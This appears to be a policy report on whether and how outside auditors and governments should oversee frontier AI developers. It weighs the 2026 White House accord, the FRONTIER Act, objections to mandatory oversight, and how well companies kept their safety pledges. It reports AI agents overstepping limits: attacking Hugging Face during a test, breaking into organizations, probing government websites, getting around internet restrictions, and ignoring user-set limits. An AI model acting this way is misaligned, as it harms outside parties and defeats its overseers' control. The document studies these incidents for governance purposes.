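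Ball is even more doubtful about officials writing standards. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that any safety rules they wrote now would probably make developers' practices worse, because nobody yet knows what the best rules are and advanced AI will keep changing the answer. He would leave the content of the rules to developers. But he objects that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish safety plans without any way to verify that the companies follow them. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its income without having an auditor. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, people argued online about whether the company had followed its own safety plan, and no trusted body could settle the dispute. Ball wants private auditors, under public supervision, to settle such disputes.

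This would be useful, but a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with two checks. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. For the largest developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, praises the bill for leaving technical details to the verifiers instead of fixing them in law.

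The lack of agreed standards is a problem for the second check. Suppose a model should produce benefits worth $200 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the expected damage is $300 billion and the model fails. No auditor can currently tell a 1% risk of this kind from a 3% one, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. The bill also leaves the trade-off between danger and benefit to a private firm, which will not satisfy people who want elected institutions to make it.

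Auditors don't have to settle these questions to establish whether a company ran the tests it described, left out bad results or released the same model it tested, and whether managers overruled the safety staff. Each of these has a factual answer that would be useful to the developer's customers, insurers and regulators. Auditors who work with several developers can also compare the developers' methods and see which safeguards fail, which is the kind of evidence a standards board would need. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to supervise the auditors, using standards approved by a government, and to have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

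British law has required company audits since 1900, about 70 years before the accounting profession issued its first national standards. Those early audits were valuable, but auditors were judged by common practice, a weakness that AI audits may share. In 1931, prosecutors charged the auditor of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, which had used hidden reserves to report profits in years when it was losing money. The jury acquitted him after leading accountants testified that many companies did the same. Parliament did not make most companies disclose such transfers until 1947, 16 years later, and Altman has predicted superintelligence in less time than that.

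## The case against mandatory outside oversight

Developers can hire outside auditors voluntarily, and some people oppose a law that would require it. Some of these opponents think developers need no outside supervision at all. Others are happy with auditors but do not trust governments, or would accept legal standards once somebody knows what good ones look like. A strong argument against a federal licensing agency may therefore not apply to letting METR read a developer's records.

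### Developers know their own systems best

The engineers who train a model hold its logs, know its history and can often trace a fault in hours. An outside official might need months to learn as much, and by then the developer could have replaced the model. Defenders of self-regulation add that developers have good reasons to use this knowledge well. Aalok Mehta, director of AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a former AI policy employee at Google, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the biggest reason is commercial. Companies want people to use their products, and people prefer products they trust. Lawsuits also put pressure on developers. A Californian legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

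The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows this approach. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that he ordered federal agencies the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the term here just means advanced AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the one-page text.

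| Clause | What each company should do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems | How strong a control must be to count as "robust" |
| Internal team | Have a team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule managers |
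| Outside auditor | Partner with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work | Who the auditor is, what it can see and whether it can publish |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | How quickly |
| Shared standards | Meet the other companies regularly to set standards and best practices | Who else takes part |
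| Later legislation | Accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time | When, and in what form |

In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) reads the auditor clause as a promise to embed outside experts in development, but the wording would also allow occasional visits.

The accord has no legal force. It contains no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of control. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is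 a Path Forward*, a former official at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, wrote that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way. The text uses "will" only about holding meetings. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the text ends by stating that the companies are "committed to doing this".

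That sentence may matter because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives the public about its own conduct. Mehta calls this the main means of enforcing the accord. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises it as a way to punish bad actors without a government licensing system. But the FTC would have to show that a promise was likely to mislead people about something important to them, which is difficult when the promise is that a control is "robust". The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. This may be soon enough to fix a chatbot's privacy settings, but it would be too late if a model had already escaped.

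Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama and now writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also wrote of an earlier Trump policy framework that "power does not regulate itself". If he is right about the accord, a company could keep every promise in the table by hiring a friendly auditor to check a few weak controls.

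The developers' expertise shows only that they should do most of the testing. A drug company also knows its drug better than anyone else, and it runs the trials itself. It then has to show the results to the Food and Drug Administration because, as Sanger notes, it may not approve its own products.

Customers can't easily punish the failures that worry people most, because they notice when a chatbot invents a fact but not when an unreleased model breaks out of a test. Liability works only if victims can prove what happened. Suppose that skipping a safety check saves a developer $50 million and adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs strangers $20 billion. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the saving. But if victims can prove the developer's fault in only one case in five, it expects to pay $40 million, less than it saved. An auditor's records would let victims prove more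 cases. The Cato Institute similarly argues in the accord's favor that audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from a genuine accident. So people who rely on lawsuits to discipline developers have good reason to want outside checks, and to worry if developers can opt out of them.

### Superintelligence is speculative, so the law should govern uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy over decades while people stayed in charge. A new AI method may appear within months, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer. Hospitals, courts and factories take longer still to adopt it, because they must reorganize their work, retrain people and satisfy existing safety rules. This gives society time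 to discover problems and fix them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. They focus on how much a system can affect its surroundings, which people can limit by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it off. They would place many defenses close to where the harm would occur. A model that helps to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies not making mistakes. Unlike people who dismiss superintelligence as marketing, someone with this view can accept that developers sincerely want to build it.

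Events in 2026 count against the part of the argument that relies on slow adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or factory had adopted them. Astra produced its mathematical results before it had any customers. If the most important user of a new model is the developer's own research department, slow adoption in hospitals gives society no extra time. A law that governed only uses would miss this danger unless legislators counted internal research and testing as uses.

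Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the Hugging Face attack was a familiar kind of security failure. Better isolation and faster alarms might have stopped it, and breaking into computers is already illegal. Solving ten mathematical problems also doesn't give a system power over anything. But somebody has to know before the next test whether the isolation is good enough, and Sanger writes that companies discovered nearly all of this year's incidents after they happened.

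Their view still allows for outside scrutiny. The 2025 essay supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. That November, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Lifland and other researchers who expect superintelligence much sooner. The two camps agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial and that governments need the capacity to follow what the industry is doing. They also agreed that governments should look out for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI without the public knowing. Governments could not detect one by regulating only the products on sale. So this view is a good argument against licensing or a ban, but its two best-known defenders want outsiders to see more of the industry's work than they do now.

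### Rules written with the leading firms may protect them

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or a regulator come to serve the interests of the regulated firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

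AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same charge against the White House accord. The six signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, they would have written rules they already meet, while smaller developers would have to build these safeguards from nothing. A $5 million audit would be trivial for the largest developers but would take 25% of revenue from a company with $20 million in sales. AI Central adds that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has publicly described the leading companies' safety campaign as a moat, meaning a barrier against competitors.

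The charge fits Amodei's June proposal in one respect. He wanted the government to be able to reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic, which sells access to models on its own servers, could comply by switching the model off. A developer that had published its model's weights could not withdraw them, so it would need to be certain of approval before publishing. Chinese developers of open-weight models compete with Anthropic, and Axios reported that in July Amodei also asked for tighter controls on the chips they use and on distillation, the technique of training a model on another model's answers.

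A rule can be right even if the people who propose it stand to gain from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors. Whether the Baptists were right did not depend on the bootleggers' profits. Amodei's company would gain from strict rules on open weights, but publishing a dangerous model's weights is harder to undo than selling access to the model.

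The leading companies also disagree too much about oversight to support the simple claim that they want it to keep out competitors. In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order that would have let developers show their models to the government up to 90 days before release. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded him not to, according to TechRound (2026), although the scheme was optional and required no license. Companies that wanted oversight to keep out competitors would hardly have fought such a mild version of it.

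Altman has tried to avoid the charge of regulatory capture. In November 2023 he wrote that he opposed it but favored regulating frontier systems. According to Axios, in July 2026 he wanted government, rather than any one company, to control the tools for slowing development and decide when to use them. Government control would also help reduce the suspicion of collusion when rivals agree to slow down.

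Legislators can reduce the danger of capture by limiting who has to comply. The FRONTIER Act would require only the largest developers to retain an IVO, so smaller competitors would not have to pay for one. Legislators can also change who writes the standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with them through a common standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable.

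Capture would remain a problem if oversight stayed voluntary. Under the accord, six companies will meet regularly to write standards for their own industry, and the Cato Institute, which favors the accord, concedes that smaller firms were not included. For anyone worried about incumbents writing the rules, that arrangement should be worse than a public process that outsiders can join and courts can review.

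### Delay could help China, and inspectors could leak secrets

When Trump declined to sign the May order, he said it "interferes with our lead over China". But most of the order had little to do with restraining developers. According to Lawfare, a leaked draft mainly directed the government to strengthen its own systems against AI-assisted cyberattacks. On June 2, Trump issued a new order, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. He probably would not have changed his mind in less than two weeks if he had thought that sharing models with the government would seriously endanger the American lead.

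The argument is much stronger against checks that delay development. Suppose the American lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and an agency reviews each new generation of models for three months while all other work stops. If Chinese developers keep working, the lead disappears after three generations. If the developer can do two months of useful work during each review, the lead lasts nine generations. An inspector who reads records while development continues might cause almost no delay.

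Chinese developers also face compulsory checks. Since August 2023, China has required public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessment concentrates on political content, so it is a poor model for preventing catastrophes. But Kimi K3 reached the frontier in a country with these rules, which makes it hard to argue that mandatory review always stops developers from competing.

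The United States also does not have to choose between a treaty and a race with China. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. If each government checked its own developers, neither would have to admit the other's inspectors. Either could still cheat, but both have reasons to avoid losing control of their own models.

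Kimi K3 also affects the argument about leaks. Its makers published the weights, so the Chinese government does not have to steal an American model of similar ability. Only work that is still ahead of Kimi K3 remains worth stealing, such as an unreleased model or the research methods behind it, and inspectors would want to see that work.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, recommended keeping copies of a model's weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Inspectors would add to that number. The known leaks came by other routes. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, including the maker of the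 Kimi models, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. These cases prove little about the risk from inspectors, because until recently hardly any inspectors had enough access to leak anything.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer has 2,000 employees with access to sensitive systems, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 18.13%. Adding six equally trustworthy evaluators raises it to about 18.18%.

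The risk would be greater if one agency collected every developer's secrets in one place, since a single theft could expose the whole industry. In 2015, the US government admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Inspectors should therefore work on the developers' own machines wherever possible, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Some risk would remain, but it would be small compared with the risk from the developers' own employees, which developers already accept.

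### A state that can stop frontier AI may also seize it

A government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. If it also controlled the most capable AI, it might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or voters, who are the usual obstacles to a dictatorship. An agency that knew what every developer had built and could order any of them to stop would make such a takeover easier. Someone who fears this can agree that companies have too much discretion and still think oversight would make things worse.

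The Cato Institute regards Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as evidence that the government's power over AI companies is open to abuse. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. The Trump administration later placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. Brookings criticized the embargo for denying the most advanced American AI to all foreign nationals.

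But the government did not need an AI oversight law for either action. It used its power as a customer and its control over exports, both of which it would have without such a law. A statute might even restrain the government by specifying when officials can intervene, what they have to prove and where a company can appeal. The Cato Institute complains that the accord does none of this, which leaves the president wide latitude to punish developers with little justification. On this point, a voluntary agreement without legal limits is more dangerous than a carefully written law.

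Oversight would still give officials new information, and a president might learn of a secret model that he could then demand. Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting inspectors to specified safety questions, leaving the evidence with the company and requiring a court's permission before anyone removed a model's weights. Those rules would not stop a president who was willing to ignore the courts, but he could also send soldiers to a laboratory that nobody had inspected.

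In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped bring the subject to public attention, proposes spreading ownership as a protection against seizure. In his model, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. The companies could also put data centers in several countries, and those countries might seize the data centers as a last resort if the host government broke its word.

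Bostrom expects this to work because many powerful people would lose money if a government took over. He also argues that it would be fairer than a nationalized American project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates a lower figure, 0.90 to 0.92, for global share ownership.

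Both figures are close to complete inequality, and we can learn little about control by comparing them. American citizens have one vote each, whereas shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares. Bostrom's illustration includes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share, and some of these might go to the founders. People too poor to invest would have no vote at all, although they would face the same risks as everyone else. Bostrom replies that charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf, and that poor people would have even less influence over a secret national project.

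Wide ownership might encourage caution for a reason Bostrom does not spell out. A pension fund might have 1% of its money in an AI company and the rest spread across the economy. If the company doubled in value, the fund would gain 1%. If the company caused an accident that wiped out a fifth of the value of everything else, the fund would lose almost 20%. The fund should therefore want the company to take a gamble only if success is at least about 20 times as likely as the accident. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would accept much worse odds. But shareholders could object only if they knew the odds, and the company's managers would control most of the evidence.

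Wide ownership is better suited to preventing seizure than to making AI safe, and it does not replace public oversight. Bostrom wants to stop governments from owning AGI but accepts that they should regulate it. He would let the host government set safety standards, block products and halt the development of more advanced models until companies met its requirements. This division of power is consistent with Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which holds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

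### Standards that come too early

A person can support outside oversight in principle and still think legislators should wait. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. He wants public rules, but he warns that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. For example, a new kind of model undermined the computing threshold in California's SB 1047 before the governor vetoed the bill.

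Holden Karnofsky, who has long written about risks from AI, suggests a way to start before the science is ready. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a personal interest in the matter. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he recommends commitments of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the weights from theft, or else delay the model. Karnofsky wants companies to write rough commitments early, try them out and revise them, so that later laws can draw on tested rules.

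This is a sensible way to discover good standards, but it lets a developer revise a commitment because a competitor is catching up as well as because it has learned something. Outsiders need to see the evidence to know which has happened. Uncertainty about standards is no reason to delay giving them access. A legislature that sets a numerical limit on risk today will probably get it wrong, but it doesn't need to know the right limit to require developers to keep records, show them to qualified outsiders and explain each change to their commitments. The records would help it set a limit later.

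## Whether developers keep their own promises

A developer that kept its safety promises even when they conflicted with its interests would need much less supervision than one that didn't. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, and researchers have tried to score how well they keep them. The scores are useful, but they mostly measure what companies have published. The events of 2026 are better evidence because several promises began to conflict with the companies' interests that year.

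### What the scorecards measure

In July 2023, the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments included letting outsiders test their models for dangers and protecting their model weights from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

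Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%.

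A zero may only mean that the researchers found no published evidence, so a score of 53% does not mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises. A company would score 53% if it kept 80% of its promises and published proof for two-thirds of those, or if it kept 53% and published proof for all of them.

The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it describes average 17%. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three available points, so the others could probably say more without helping anyone steal their weights.

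Some of the points were also too easy to earn. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. The study has no baseline, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what they did six months after making a commitment. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such requirement, so anyone who repeats the study for that accord will face the same problem.

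Companies may also be publishing less information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, such as the data and computing power behind their main model. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had rewritten many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Six companies that appear in both editions scored lower, with falls ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, but harder questions could explain some of the decline. The clearest evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

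Most of these companies never promised to disclose this information, so withholding it doesn't break a promise, but it does make their other promises harder to check. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and has less to lose by revealing its methods than a company at the frontier.

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. The grades came from seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got the highest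 overall score, 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are expert opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on the subject. It organized the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that call. Readers who disagree with the call have reason to discount the grades somewhat.

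The index is stronger where it compares a company's old policies with its new ones, because anyone can repeat the comparison. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's current safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. The same four companies also reversed bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026. A company's safety framework is therefore a fairly poor guide to what it will consider binding two years later.

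### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge is the best documented of the four. The company was the first to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has kept a public record of changes to it. The policy originally relied on if-then commitments and grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, were for models that could help people make biological weapons.

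| Date | What Anthropic promised or changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training if safety measures fall behind, except perhaps in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Keep the promise, but with a wider exception for when a competitor races ahead without similar safeguards |
| March 2025 | Drop a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below it |
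| May 2025 | Exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop, and activate ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Remove the promise to pause and replace it with narrower conditions |
| April to July 2026 | Revise the policy four more times |

Anthropic (2023) called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "public commitment" that would evolve over time. The accompanying announcement said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work could not keep up. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and put the exceptions in a footnote.

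The policy did affect what Anthropic built. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, credits the old version with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons (Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). That took work from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks it would not have happened without something like the policy. Anthropic (2026) says it put ASL-3 into practice at a reasonable cost.

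The later levels looked much harder to meet. They would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to do this in time without Anthropic pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. When the company removed the promise, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within about two years its models would reach the capabilities that would have required keeping it.

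Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of two developers who would both be better off slowing down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

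Anthropic also says that its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't convincingly argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A pause based on evidence like this might not have persuaded anyone else to stop. The old policy may also have discouraged honesty, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very burdensome duties.

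Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and the delay lasts only as long as the lead does. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, and Anthropic has not yet matched those safeguards. This second promise is much weaker than it looks because it depends on every competitor. If there are four and each is 80% likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 41%, assuming they decide independently. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, which competitors rarely give one another.

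In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They also pointed out that Anthropic would still be evaluating itself, and that if competition was the real problem, it should push harder for laws that apply to everyone. Amodei's legislative proposals in June and November partly met that last criticism.

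People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky says the company always reserved the right to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, but he accepts that it is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One critic, commenting on LessWrong under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had told him the policy was binding. He argued that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims but that he had seen few specific examples. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described the change as abandoning many earlier commitments.

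Anthropic does not seem to have broken the promise while it was in force. It rewrote the promise openly, gave reasons and left its existing safeguards in place. But changing the rule before reaching a dangerous point, instead of breaking it then, does not help someone who had counted on Anthropic to stop there. The policy also continues to change. The contents page of the July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February.

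### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave itself four years and put Ilya Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, in charge of the work. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed people who knew the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

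The pledge was also less generous than it sounded. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, but a growing AI company soon has far more. If its capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year. Many people probably remembered the pledge as a fifth of everything. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI kept it, because they couldn't see how the company divided its computing power between teams. Unlike a pause, this promise did not depend on what competitors did. If OpenAI had published the figures each year, anyone could have checked whether it kept the promise.

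### When companies did slow down

The record since August 2026 is more favorable to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped valuable work for safety reasons, though no law required them to.

| When | What the company stopped | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls | An assessment of Astra's hacking ability, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face became public |
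| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training for models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and some riskier kinds of training, for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Further incidents with its agents |
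| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Amodei's September call to slow down, and the summer's incidents |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News reports disagree about which incident led to OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that got around internet restrictions on September 20. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

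The companies have said little about how much these pauses set them back, apart from OpenAI's remark about "a real competitive cost". One rough measure is the share of a company's lead that a pause uses up. If a company is three months ahead, a two-week pause uses up about 15% of its lead and a six-week pause 46%. By that measure, Anthropic's November delay was a serious sacrifice and OpenAI's August one was modest. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted its largest run, so the August pause did not delay the product for long. OpenAI's September pause covered much more work, and Google released new models while competitors held back.

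Fear of the authorities may have contributed to OpenAI's decisions to pause. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission began looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack in early September, after OpenAI's first pauses but before its larger one. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much these inquiries influenced it. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it would also have had ordinary business reasons to find out why before continuing.

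OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that the company sometimes acts on its own findings. OpenAI's tests showed, before any customer had used the model, that it did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. The public learned of the decision when The Wall Street Journal reported it on September 28, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). However, a model that ignores limits is also a bad product, especially a week after another OpenAI model had done the same. OpenAI gave up some revenue by shelving the model, but it may not have had to choose safety over its commercial interests.

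Anthropic's November delay came nine months after the company removed its promise to pause. The new policy did not clearly require a delay, since Anthropic was not comfortably ahead of everyone else. Written promises were therefore a poor guide to what companies did. Four companies weakened pledges that might have obliged them to stop, and two of them later stopped although they were not clearly obliged to.

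### The incidents and how the public learned of them

The pauses would be more reassuring if companies had found their problems before anyone else suffered from them. In several cases they did not.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Hugging Face, on July 16 |
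| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during tests | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic, on July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | By late September | OpenAI, in late September |
| An OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training | September 20 | In time to stop the training run | OpenAI, by September 25 |

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI was running the test the agents were taking part in, but it did not identify them as the attackers until a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published the report on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended and the same day METR published its independent investigation. Some of that delay was reasonable, because an early explanation might have been wrong. The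 week before OpenAI identified its agents is more worrying, because a more capable swarm could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

Anthropic's break-ins took longer to become public. Its tests had exposed real organizations by mistake as early as April, at least three months before the company disclosed the incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that harmful code from one model had run on 15 computer systems. Anthropic made its announcement exactly two weeks after Hugging Face's. The attack on Hugging Face may have led Anthropic to search its own records, in which case one company's disclosure helped uncover another's problem. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September.

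By then disclosure had become faster. OpenAI caught the September 20 agent during training, stopped the run and told the public within five days. That is an improvement, but it came while senators, regulators and reporters were watching the company. The known cases probably also underrepresent incidents that stayed inside a developer, because those were the easiest to keep quiet.

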